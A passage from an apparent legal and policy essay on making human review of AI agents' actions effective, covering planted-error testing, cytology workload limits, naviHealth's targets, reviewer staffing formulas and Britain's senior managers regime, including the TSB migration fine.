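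Planting errors works best where there is a lot to review. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly lie between 50% and 90%. If the reviewer catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 61% to 79%. If one request in 50 is planted, someone who answers 200 requests a day would see 100 planted ones in 25 working days, while someone who gets ten serious requests a week would need almost ten years. Companies that reserve human approval for a few dangerous actions will have to plant a much larger share, combine the results of several reviewers or run separate practice sessions.

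### Training for multi-step work

None of these experiments tested people who supervise agents through long tasks. The students and physicians judged one instruction, alarm or case at a time. An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look reasonable, as in the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues. Practice with single bad commands might not help a reviewer notice that kind of harm, just as practice with missed alarms did not help Bahner's students notice a wrong diagnosis.

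Employers could plant whole sequences, with the mistake in an early step and the request for approval several steps later. These sequences would take longer to write, and a reviewer could complete only a few in an hour. Research on forcing functions has a similar gap. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* applies them to an AI's plans for writing tasks, where a mistake can't delete anything. *AI Watchdog* reports no known study that tests whether forcing functions protect people from manipulative designs over several turns of conversation.

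How long the benefit lasts is just as uncertain. Skitka and Bahner tested people only within hours of training them. Agents also change faster than the machines in these studies did, so a reviewer who has practised on last year's failures may look for mistakes that the current model no longer makes.

### What a course certificate proves in court

After an accident, a certificate showing that the reviewer took a course is some evidence that the employer took reasonable care, especially if a regulator or industry body recommends the course. But the claimant can ask whether the course included anything known to work. A slideshow warning staff not to trust AI too much resembles the instructions that failed in Skitka's experiment.

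How much the training helps also matters for causation. Skitka's lesson prevented about a third of commission errors, so it probably would not have saved a given victim. Practice with missed alarms cut the share of students who overlooked the first one from 80% to 18%, a drop of over three-quarters. A claimant with that result would have a better argument, but a court should hesitate to give it much weight because the study had only two dozen students.

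A training certificate can also hurt the reviewer. The employer may argue that the reviewer is solely to blame because they had learned about automation bias and still approved the action. A reviewer with a certificate but no time to read the requests would then be in a moral crumple zone, blamed for an error they had little chance to catch.

The evidence supports a more practical programme, in which new reviewers would first practise on realistic failures of every kind they are likely to meet, with feedback after each one. The employer would then plant further failures in their ordinary work, along with odd but harmless requests, and record how many of each they refuse. Reviewers whose catch rate fell would practise again, and all reviewers would do so after a major change to the agent. No experiment has established how often reviewers should repeat the practice, so the employer would have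 to decide from these records.

Reviewers would also need to be free to use what they learn. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and says that overriding it should carry "no career cost under a throughput metric". Debby Day's productivity score at Cigna would have failed that condition. An employer should also consider whether its own screens or staffing are causing a low catch rate. If most reviewers miss the same planted request, more training is unlikely to be the best remedy.

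An employer that finds its reviewers catch 30% of errors and does nothing has created evidence against itself, so some lawyers may advise clients not to measure. Courts could remove that incentive by treating the failure to test a safeguard as carelessness too, at least where a test would take a few hours of staff time a year.

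## Workload limits for people who screen cervical smears

Training does little for reviewers who don't have time to use it. Since 1992 the US government has limited how fast cytotechnologists, or screeners, may work. They examine Pap smears, which are samples of cells from the cervix, under a microscope for cancer and for changes that can lead to it. Most smears are normal. A supervisor must confirm the slides a screener finds abnormal, but a screener's decision that a slide is normal is usually final because the laboratory rechecks only a sample of those.

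### The "Pap mills" of 1987

*Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) traces the limit to a November 1987 *Wall Street Journal* headline about cut-rate "Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush. Some laboratories paid by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. State legislators summarized the newspaper's findings in a resolution that appears in the Virginia Board of Health Professions' *Review of the Need to Regulate Cytotechnologists and Cytotechnicians in Virginia* (1989). They wrote that many screeners held more than one job and that people get worse at telling cells apart as they tire.

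California already had a limit, but laboratories could easily get around it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*, a laboratory could not ask a screener to read more than 75 slides a day, but screeners could volunteer to read more, and those paid by the slide had a reason to. The head of the state's screeners' association estimated that about 150 people in the Los Angeles area worked two screening jobs and averaged 150 to 250 slides a day. In 1988 Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, which called for a national limit.

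### What the federal rule requires

US regulation 42 CFR 493.1274 prohibits anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours, however many laboratories they work for. They must spread those 100 slides over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes each, so someone who screens for four hours may read only 50. Under the regulation, the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target".

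Each screener also has a personal limit. The technical supervisor, normally a pathologist, sets it from the screener's results and reassesses it at least every six months. Those results come partly from a second look at 10% or more of the cases that screeners called negative. The laboratory picks some of these cases at random and others from women at higher risk, and must finish the check before it reports those cases. When a woman is found to have cancer or a serious precancer, the laboratory must also re-examine any of her normal smears from the previous five years that it still has.

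The 10% check is better for measuring screeners' performance than for catching the abnormal smears they miss. Suppose a screener calls 900 smears negative and ten of them are abnormal. A random tenth will include one of the ten, on average, and the second reader may miss it too. By one published estimate, rescreening finds only 30% of missed cases. Over many months, though, the laboratory learns which screeners miss more than their colleagues.

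Laboratories seem to have made little use of personal limits. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, told Paxton that 95% to 99% of screeners had the maximum as their limit. He said he had never seen a laboratory catch its own screeners going too fast, because the paper forms made it hard to compare the number of slides with the hours worked. When government inspectors find such a breach, the laboratory has to rescreen every slide the screener read that day.

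### Counting slides when a machine picks the fields

In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans a slide and picks 22 small areas, called fields of view, for the screener to examine. The screener can report the smear as negative if all 22 look normal, but has to examine the whole slide if any looks abnormal. The FDA allowed a screener up to 200 slides a day with this machine and, in 2008, up to 170 with a rival, FocalPoint.

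Those figures came from short working days. Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, reports that the fastest screener in the ThinPrep trial, with an average of 230 slides a day, had screened for only about 4.2 hours a day. The manufacturer had scaled the number up to eight hours, which assumes that screeners don't slow down or take breaks. Elsheikh also calculated that at 200 slides a day, each slide would get 144 seconds. Handling and computer work take 91 of those seconds, which leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field.

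In 2010 the FDA made its rules for counting slides stricter but kept the nominal maximum of 100 a day. Under the FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*, a slide counts as 0.5 if the screener looks only at the fields the machine selected, 1 if they examine the whole slide by hand, and 1.5 if they do both. If a share *f* of machine-read slides goes on to a full review, each slide counts as 0.5 + *f* on average, and the daily maximum is 100 ÷ (0.5 + *f*) slides.

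| Share of slides that get a full review | Average count per slide | Most slides in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 200 |
| 15% | 0.65 | 153 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 142 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 133 |

This count reflects the work better than a flat 200, but each full review uses up a whole slide of the day's allowance, so a screener under pressure to process more slides has a reason to decide that an odd-looking cell is normal. To counter this, the American Society of Cytopathology's task force, which Elsheikh chaired, recommended that screeners fully review at least 15% of slides, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal findings if that is higher. The same problem would arise with AI agents if an employer counted approvals per hour and gave no credit for opening the files behind a request.

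### What happened when screeners sped up

The best direct evidence comes from a laboratory in Indianapolis. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (2010), Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick et al. followed three screeners through 9,667 smears over eight weeks. The screeners used the ThinPrep machine and had no other duties. For the first three weeks they worked at their usual speed, and for the next three they went as fast as they felt was safe. For the last two, the researchers asked them to go about 15% faster still. Colleagues rescreened every slide.

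| | Usual speed | Final two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides that got a full review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Smears called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Abnormal smears missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The rise in missed cases could be chance (P = .08), and the fall in abnormal findings is less certain than it looks because the published counts for the last phase don't match the 8.3%. One count is 300 abnormal smears among 3,107, or 9.7%, while the three screeners' individual counts add up to 267, or 8.6%. All three rates are below 10.4%, but if 300 is correct, the difference could easily be chance. A second study, with three other screeners and the FocalPoint machine, found a larger fall, from 15.5% to 10.5%, as their workload rose from 77 to 114 slides a day. Elsheikh also co-wrote that study, so it isn't fully independent.

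In interviews afterwards, the screeners said they had treated the higher figure as a quota, although the researchers had told them it was an expectation and not a quota. Two of them used timers to keep pace. The screeners ignored subtle signs that would normally have led them to examine the whole slide, and they stopped showing difficult cases to colleagues because it took too long. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They also thought less about the patients and felt guilty about it. An employer that gives reviewers a "guideline" for approvals per hour should expect them to treat it as a quota and check less carefully.

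The fast pace was also legal under the FDA's count. With 20.1% of slides fully reviewed, 118.5 slides count as about 83, and the limit for the 6.7 hours the screeners spent screening is about 84. A laboratory can therefore follow the rule and still work at a speed that probably makes its screeners miss more. The task force recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 counted slides per screener, with at most seven hours of screening in a shift and compulsory breaks away from the microscope. Some states are stricter than the federal government. California limits screeners to 80 slides a day, and Wadsworth Center (2026), New York's public health laboratory, has proposed a limit of 80 for gynecologic slides.

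### naviHealth's 1% target

A workload limit caps how much work an employer may give one person. Many employers set targets that push people to do more, and some targets also specify which answer reviewers should give.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to forecast how long older patients would need rehabilitation in a nursing home. According to an Ars Technica report reposted by the AI Incident Database, the news outlet STAT obtained documents with instructions for case managers to keep stays within 3% of the forecast in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Staff who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One of them, Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork.

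On a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, she would have had slightly more room. Fifty such patients would have 1,000 forecast days, so she could go over by ten days in total, and a single patient who needed ten extra days would use up the whole margin. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) says that doctors, who were supposed to be a further check, deferred to the algorithm even when staff argued that a patient needed more time.

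NaviHealth told KFF Health News that nH Predict helps plan a patient's discharge and is not used to make coverage decisions, and that its forecasts "are estimates only". That may describe the software accurately, but an estimate works as an instruction if a manager can fire someone for departing from it.

The families of two patients sued in November 2023. One patient was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed these denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. The 90% covers only appealed denials, though news reports often call it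 an error rate. Out of 10,000 denials, those figures would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% can't be applied to the other 9,980 denials, and nobody knows how many of those were wrong.

In the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the judge found several state-law claims preempted but let the contract claims continue (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). Those claims rest on plan documents stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026). The case against Cigna over its doctors' 1.2-second reviews depends on a similar promise. In March 2026, a magistrate judge granted at least part of the UnitedHealth plaintiffs' document requests in six of seven categories (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in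 AI coverage denial case*).

In May the court moved the deadlines for gathering evidence and seeking class certification. UnitedHealth later asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a regulator-approved price. The plaintiffs objected in August, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), that the deadline for new defences had passed over a year earlier. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

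### California's ban on pharmacy quotas

Since January 2022, California's SB 362 has barred pharmacy chains from judging individual pharmacists or technicians against a fixed number or formula for prescriptions filled, services provided or revenue. Chains may not tell staff about such quotas either. They may still measure a whole store's revenue and assess how well its staff look after patients.

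There is little evidence on whether the ban made patients safer. No published study appears to have compared dispensing errors before and after it, and such a study would be difficult because California didn't make pharmacies report their errors to an outside body until a later law, AB 1286, passed in 2023. The ban also doesn't stop a chain from imposing much the same pace without a quota, by scheduling one pharmacist for 400 prescriptions. AB 1286 deals with this more directly by giving the pharmacist in charge a say over staffing.

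### How many reviewers a queue needs

An employer that uses AI agents can estimate the staff it needs with a short formula:

reviewers = requests per hour × minutes per review ÷ (60 × share of time spent reviewing)

Suppose agents send 400 requests an hour, a proper review takes three minutes and reviewers spend 80% of their time reviewing. The requests then need 1,200 minutes of review every hour. Each reviewer can review for 48 minutes of each hour, so the employer needs 25 reviewers.

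The 80% may be too high. Elsheikh cites surveys in which smear screeners spent five to six hours a day screening, or around 70% of an eight-hour shift. At 70%, the employer needs 29 reviewers. The employer should base the three minutes on a test, using planted errors, of how many bad requests people catch at different speeds.

Twenty-five reviewers are also enough only if requests arrive evenly. If 480 arrive in one hour, 80 are still waiting at the end, and the backlog never clears because the next 400 requests take up all of the following hour. Reviewers will then be tempted to read faster. The employer should staff for its busy hours (30 reviewers here) or make the agents wait.

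A claimant's lawyer can use the same formula in reverse. If the company had only five reviewers for those 400 requests, each request got at most 36 seconds on average. The lawyer needs only the staff rota and the request log to show this, and the company could have done the same calculation before the accident.

### Authority to refuse

Even 25 reviewers are of little use without authority to refuse, and a line in a job description doesn't create it.

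The employer must not score reviewers on how many requests they approve or how quickly. The Indianapolis screeners' timers suggest that banning formal quotas isn't enough. Time spent refusing a request or asking a colleague should count as work done. Managers can plant harmless requests as well as bad ones, so they can still spot a reviewer who refuses everything.

Reviewers also need the power to pause all requests of a particular kind. If a reviewer refuses the same dangerous request from six agents, a seventh may still send it to someone less careful, so requests of that kind should stop until somebody finds the cause. The software must also treat an unanswered request as refused. If requests go through automatically after ten minutes, then when the queue is long, some will go through before anyone has reviewed them.

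Finally, the employer has to protect people who refuse. In most US states an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason unless a contract or statute forbids it, so a reviewer who delays an important launch risks being fired. A written promise of protection helps, especially if someone outside the team that wants the approvals rules on complaints. The employer should also record each refusal and its reason. This would help in a case like Lynch's, where naviHealth's alleged reasons for firing her included both the missed target and late paperwork, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which mattered more.

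### Cost, delay and arbitrary caps

Careful review is expensive. Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993), an article critical of the smear rules, reports that the average price of a Pap test in New York rose from $10 to $30 after the state introduced similar rules in 1988. Some of that rise may only have corrected prices that were too low to pay for a proper reading. The Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* says some laboratories had charged as little as $1 a smear to win doctors' other business.

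The more serious worry is that poorer women would stop having the test. If slower reading raised the share of disease found from 60% to 80%, a quarter of women would have to drop out to cancel the gain, or fewer if those at highest risk dropped out first.

For AI agents, whether review is worth its cost depends on how risky the requests are. If a reviewer costs $50 an hour, the 25 reviewers cost $1,250 an hour, or about $3 a request. Suppose one request in 1,000 would cause $20,000 of harm and reviewers catch half of these. Each review then prevents $10 of harm on average, which is more than it costs, so skipping it would be negligent under Hand's test. If only one request in 10,000 is dangerous, each review prevents $1 of harm on average and isn't worth its cost. The employer should then send only the riskier requests to people.

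Delay is a bigger problem for laboratories than for companies that run AI agents. A laboratory can't choose how many women need a smear, and screeners have often been scarce. About 20% of California's screener posts were empty in 1988, and *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* describes shortages that continue today. A company decides how many agents to run, so if 25 reviewers can't keep up, it can run fewer agents or give them less dangerous work. Delay is a stronger objection for urgent actions, such as cutting off a hacker's access, where waiting may do more harm than a mistake. A company could approve these actions in advance, as long as someone can reverse them quickly.

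The cap of 100 slides was arbitrary. *Cytology Workload Issues*, an FDA presentation (Gutierrez, 2016), says it came from expert consensus, and the pathologist Ann Moriarty told Paxton that nobody had any scientific backing for it. A later government study timed 102 screeners and found that the typical full review took about as long as the cap assumes, but it did not measure their accuracy. Bredt reported that some pathologists think 100 is too many for anyone, while others believe that certain screeners do better at higher speeds because they get into a rhythm.

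Even so, Moriarty considers workload limits one of the main reasons that screening has improved since 1988, and far more effective than the proficiency tests that screeners must take. Laboratories also changed how they prepared and rechecked slides in those years, so nobody can isolate the effect of the limits. Although a numerical limit is imperfect, an inspector can check compliance with a calculator, and the limit stops a careless laboratory from winning business by reading 200 slides a day.

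A single workload limit would work much worse for AI agents, because their requests vary far more than slides do. A reviewer who spent 4.8 minutes on every request would waste time on a one-line edit and have too little for a plan to move a company's payroll. Lawmakers could copy the less well-known part of the smear rule and require each deployer to set a personal limit for every reviewer, based on that reviewer's measured catch rate. Inspectors would need to enforce this, because otherwise deployers might give nearly everyone the highest limit allowed, as Bredt says laboratories did.

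## Britain's senior managers regime

The executive who decides how many people review AI agents' actions can prevent more errors than any one reviewer, but that executive's name seldom appears in the approval log. Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each top executive of a bank, insurer or investment firm is personally accountable for a defined part of the business, and this responsibility is recorded in advance.

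Two regulators enforce the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety and soundness of banks and insurers. Executives don't have to approve individual transactions, so the regime is an alternative to requiring another approval from someone below them, as Amazon reportedly did with its senior engineers.

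### Why Parliament wanted named executives

Before the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators approved people for senior posts but often couldn't establish afterwards who had been in charge of what. HBOS, one of the country's largest banks, needed a rescue that year. The regulator fined Peter Cummings, who had run the bank's corporate lending, £500,000, but fined no other HBOS executive. A parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or saying that decisions had been made collectively.

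Later that year, Parliament passed a law creating the new regime. It has covered banks since March 2016, insurers since 2018 and most other financial firms since 2019.

### Named roles and reasonable steps

A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or head of risk. It writes a statement of responsibilities for each of these people, and banks and larger firms also draw up a map showing how the statements fit together.

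"Certification" covers staff below senior managers whose mistakes could do serious harm. Their employer, not the regulator, must confirm every year that they are fit for the job. Basic conduct rules, including a duty to act with due skill, care and diligence, bind nearly everyone else. A bank employee who rubber-stamps an agent's requests can therefore still face personal discipline, even though senior managers are also accountable.

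Senior managers must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business within the rules. Regulators judge those steps against what a competent person in that post would have done at the time, without hindsight. They can enforce this requirement through a statutory "duty of responsibility" or a conduct rule for senior managers, and both require less proof than a negligence claim.

| | Negligence claim | Duty of responsibility | Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 |
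|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The injured person | FCA or PRA | FCA or PRA |
| What they must prove | Duty, breach, causation and harm | The firm broke a rule, the manager was in charge of that area, and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach | The manager did not take reasonable steps to ensure that their area complied |
| Must a proper check have prevented the harm? | Yes | No | No |
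| Usual result | Compensation | Fine, censure or loss of approval | Fine, censure or loss of approval |

Under the 2013 Act, when a bank broke a rule, the senior manager in charge would have been liable unless they could prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped that provision before anyone had used it, so the regulator now has to prove that the manager's steps were inadequate.

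Regulators can also ban someone from the industry. FCA rules prevent a firm from paying an employee's fine, and Judge Kang imposed a similar restriction when he fined Lenden Webb. A separate criminal offence covers senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail. It carries up to seven years in prison, but prosecutors have never used it.

### The letter that TSB's chief information officer relied on

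In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed almost at once, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took TSB about eight months to resolve. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) sets out what he signed and what he failed to check.

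TSB had been running on the systems of its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to its own platform, partly to save money. Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, built the British version and would run it afterwards. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, with whom TSB had no contracts. Abarca's statement of responsibilities made him responsible for designing and managing the migration, and he managed the relationship with SABIS. He had run SABIS's Spanish company until he joined TSB, which may help explain why he trusted SABIS.

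| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | A risk report tells the board that TSB still cannot see all the risks in SABIS's services. Abarca and other executives report defects in services that have already moved. |
| April 4–5, 2018 | SABIS asks its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they are ready. Three do so within a day. SABIS then writes to Abarca that it is confident. |
| April 10 | The fourth supplier confirms. The board meets to decide whether to give up its fallback option with Lloyds. |
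| April 17 | SABIS completes the tests that were unfinished when it wrote. Abarca signs his attestation. |
| April 18 | The board considers a 972-page memo recommending the migration. |
| April 20–22 | TSB migrates, and services fail. |

SABIS's letter was partly a prediction, because some tests were unfinished. The company wrote that "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". All but one of the suppliers' confirmations also came with outstanding tasks or tests. Abarca did not ask whether SABIS had challenged its suppliers' answers or request an updated letter before he signed.

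Abarca's attestation dealt with SABIS in one paragraph, which ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board never received SABIS's letter, which was in an online data room with the other evidence but not in the board's papers. The directors therefore relied on Abarca's word. He had relied on SABIS's confirmation, which was based partly on assurances from the suppliers.

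The PRA concluded that he had breached Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2. In its press release, the Bank of England also faulted him for not ensuring that TSB kept reassessing whether SABIS could do the work. The PRA found that his conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position, but did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It set the fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, then took off 30% because he settled. He paid £81,620, or about five and a half weeks' pay. TSB paid £18.9 million to the PRA and £29.75 million to the FCA.

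A stricter letter might not have prevented the disruption. The direct causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and a supplier that wrongly believed it was ready could have sincerely confirmed this again. The PRA found that Abarca's failings contributed to the disruption, but it didn't have to prove that a tougher question would have exposed the faults. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable.

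### When the assurance is about an AI agent

In a hypothetical case, a bank's chief operations officer wants an agent to propose freezing accounts that look fraudulent, with an employee approving each freeze. The vendor, which licenses the underlying model from a developer, writes to her that it expects the agent to be accurate by the launch date. It adds that human review will catch any remaining errors. She tells the board that she is satisfied.

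She would be repeating Abarca's mistakes. On the PRA's reasoning, she should find out which tests are complete and what they showed, and ask again just before the board decides. She should also ask whether the vendor has checked the model developer's claims or just passed them on. If a pilot froze the wrong accounts, she should reconsider whether the vendor can do the job. A contract that requires good testing isn't enough, because the PRA held that a firm's actual oversight must match what its contracts require. The board should see the vendor's letter, including its caveats.

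Assurances about an agent also go out of date faster. TSB migrated once, but a vendor may replace the model behind an agent several times a year, and test results from the old model are weak evidence of how the new one will behave. The officer would need new tests after each major change.

The senior manager also needs to check the claim about human review. She can work out how much time her staff have for each proposed freeze, and plant wrongful ones to see how many they catch. If they catch only 30%, she can hire more reviewers or let the agent propose fewer freezes, which the employees who review the freezes have no power to do.

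### Parliament and the regulators in 2026

Britain has no separate rules for AI in finance. *AI regulation in financial services*, a December 2025 briefing by the law firm BCLP, reports that the FCA told Parliament's Treasury Committee it would rely on existing rules, including the senior managers regime. The FCA also said that individuals in financial firms were "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers.

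The committee's report in January criticized the regulators for waiting to see what would happen. The committee wanted the FCA to issue practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on the level of assurance that senior managers need when their firms use AI. Also in January, Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that lawyers wanted clarity too.

The regulators saw no need for a new senior role dedicated to AI. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, expects attention to fall on whoever holds the chief operations function, who normally runs the firm's technology. That would suit a case like TSB's, but it suits an agent less well when the head of lending sets the targets, the head of operations buys the software and a third executive employs the reviewers. A bank that wants the regime to work should write into a senior manager's statement of responsibilities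 the job of deciding how many reviewers there are and what the agent may do without them.

In July 2025 the government said it wanted to halve the regime's administrative burden, and reforms followed in April 2026. The regulators had proposed giving firms more time to seek approval for temporary senior managers and letting them file updated statements of responsibilities less often. The second proposal matters for AI because responsibility for an agent can move between departments quickly. If the filed statement is months old, the firm needs its own records to show who was in charge on the day of an accident.

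The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned on AI in consumer finance, appeared in early July, after the MPs' criticism, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026). It describes a range of human roles, from operators, who direct the system as a tool, to observers, who watch it work and step in if necessary. Someone who approves the system's actions falls between the two. As staff move towards observing, frontline employees sign off fewer decisions, and the executive who chose the arrangement becomes easier to identify than any employee who made the mistake.

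On October 19 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, drawn from its supervision of firms and from companies testing AI with its help. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) is guidance on existing rules and adds no new ones. Its three subjects are the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The briefing advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

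The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). That was almost exactly the PRA's complaint about Abarca and SABIS. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect more supervision and enforcement because the FCA had found failings at more than 200 firms.

*BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), a November article by Rundle in Investment Week, argues that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability.

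A statement on AI agents followed on November 24. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), responsibility stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers, even if another company supplies the system. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. The burden of proof stays with the regulator, which must show that an executive took inadequate steps before it can fine them. But an executive who couldn't answer a supervisor's questions on these points would give the regulator much of that proof.

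The FCA has also asked firms to work out how they will recognize a customer's own agent, what the customer has authorized it to do and whether to accept payments on its instructions. Its guidance for consumers, described in Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), gives them a choice between approving each transaction and setting limits within which an agent can act. Someone who approves every small payment may soon click as automatically as the programmers did. Spending limits avoid that problem if the bank enforces them, because the agent can't exceed them even when its owner isn't paying attention.

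### Does the blame reach the right person?

The regime's main attraction is that it holds people responsible for things they can change. Under a British-style rule, an executive at naviHealth would have been responsible for the target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the algorithm's forecast. An executive at Uber would have had to defend removing the second person from the test cars. Neither could have just blamed an employee's inattention, because the regulator would have asked what the executive had done about it.

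Regulators have seldom used this power. Abarca's fine, seven years after the regime began, seems to have been the first for failing to oversee part of a business. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* describes it as the first the firm knew of for an individual's conduct under the regime. However, the regulators had fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, which broke a conduct rule that also binds ordinary staff.

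With so few cases, fines alone can't deter much. If one in a hundred executives who made Abarca's mistake had to pay what he paid, the expected cost to each would be about £800, far less than the bonus some might earn for launching on time. Damage to their careers is probably a bigger deterrent, since the regulators publish the executive's name and the details of the case. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said it had improved behaviour. But firms have little reason to tell their regulator otherwise, and the survey didn't measure whether they made fewer mistakes.

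How much an executive must understand is also uncertain. Nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, so no executive could meet a duty to understand the system in that sense. The TSB case suggests a more realistic standard. The PRA faulted Abarca for not finding out how much testing a letter was based on, which he could have done by asking. It didn't fault him for missing errors in the code. An executive who doesn't know how the model works can still know what an agent may do unsupervised, how often it has gone wrong, how many errors the reviewers catch and how to switch it off.

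The threat of personal liability can also produce paperwork in place of oversight. TSB's executives filled in a grid of assurance questions, and its consultants wrote more than 40 reports. The executives headed different departments, but their attestations of readiness were identical apart from Abarca's extra paragraph about SABIS, so they look a lot like rubber stamps. With an AI agent, the executive could ask for a form confirming that "a human reviews every decision", and everyone below could sign it truthfully even if they approved each request in four seconds. A regulator can discourage this by asking for a few measurements, such as the reviewers' catch rate and the time they get per request, before it asks for any attestation.

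Abarca was not in a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, because he had real control. He had been instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017, which shows that he could say no. He may still look like a scapegoat, because he is the only person the regulators have fined over the migration. The timetable originally came from Sabadell, the board approved the migration, and a review that TSB commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May criticized the directors for not challenging the executives enough. Abarca's fine seems fair, but it is harder to justify that no other individual was fined.

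An executive with less power would have a better complaint about being held responsible. If a bank names a head of AI but leaves the budget and the launch date with the chief executive, the head of AI becomes a more senior crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions they did not control. Regulators could guard against this by comparing the statement of responsibilities with the decisions the person could make. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) interprets the FCA's position to be that using AI does not reduce senior managers' accountability, even when the system is outsourced. That position is sensible only where the manager can refuse the system or change the supplier.

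The regime also covers only financial firms. There is no equivalent for a hospital pharmacy or a software company whose agent deletes a customer's database. Even in finance, the regime may not cover the model's developer. The FCA has warned that calling a business a technology provider doesn't remove the need for authorization, but a company that only supplies a model to a bank may not need it. The bank's executive then answers to the regulator for a system that someone else built, and has to use the contract to get information from the developer.

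### Australia and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Australia has a similar system, the Financial Accountability Regime, which has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension funds since March 2025. It relies more on pay. Firms must generally hold back at least 40% of an accountable executive's bonus for four years, and must cut it if the executive fails in their duties. Regulators can disqualify executives, but the law sets no fine for an executive's own failure to take reasonable steps. Penalising executives through their bonuses depends less on enforcement cases, which are rare, but it leaves employers to decide whether their own executives have failed. The regime is too new for good evidence of its effects.

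The United States has had a narrower rule since 2002. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their company's accounts and the controls behind them. Wilfully certifying a false report can bring 20 years in prison. But prosecutors must prove what the executive knew, which is much harder than proving that the executive failed to take reasonable steps. The first chief executive they charged under the Act was Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

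Many American executives protect themselves by having their subordinates sign certificates too. This can put useful questions to the people who know the answers, but it can also recreate TSB's chain of assurances, in which each person relies on the signature of someone more junior.

Research on the Act's effects is mixed. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in a 2008 study that after 2002 companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but did more to raise their profits through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach a target. The Act also tightened the rules for auditors, so these changes can't be attributed to the certificates alone. Companies could respond in a similar way if executives had to certify that a person approves everything an AI agent does, because the cheapest way to comply would be to hire people who click quickly. Complying that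 way would be harder if the certificate had to state the reviewers' measured catch rate.
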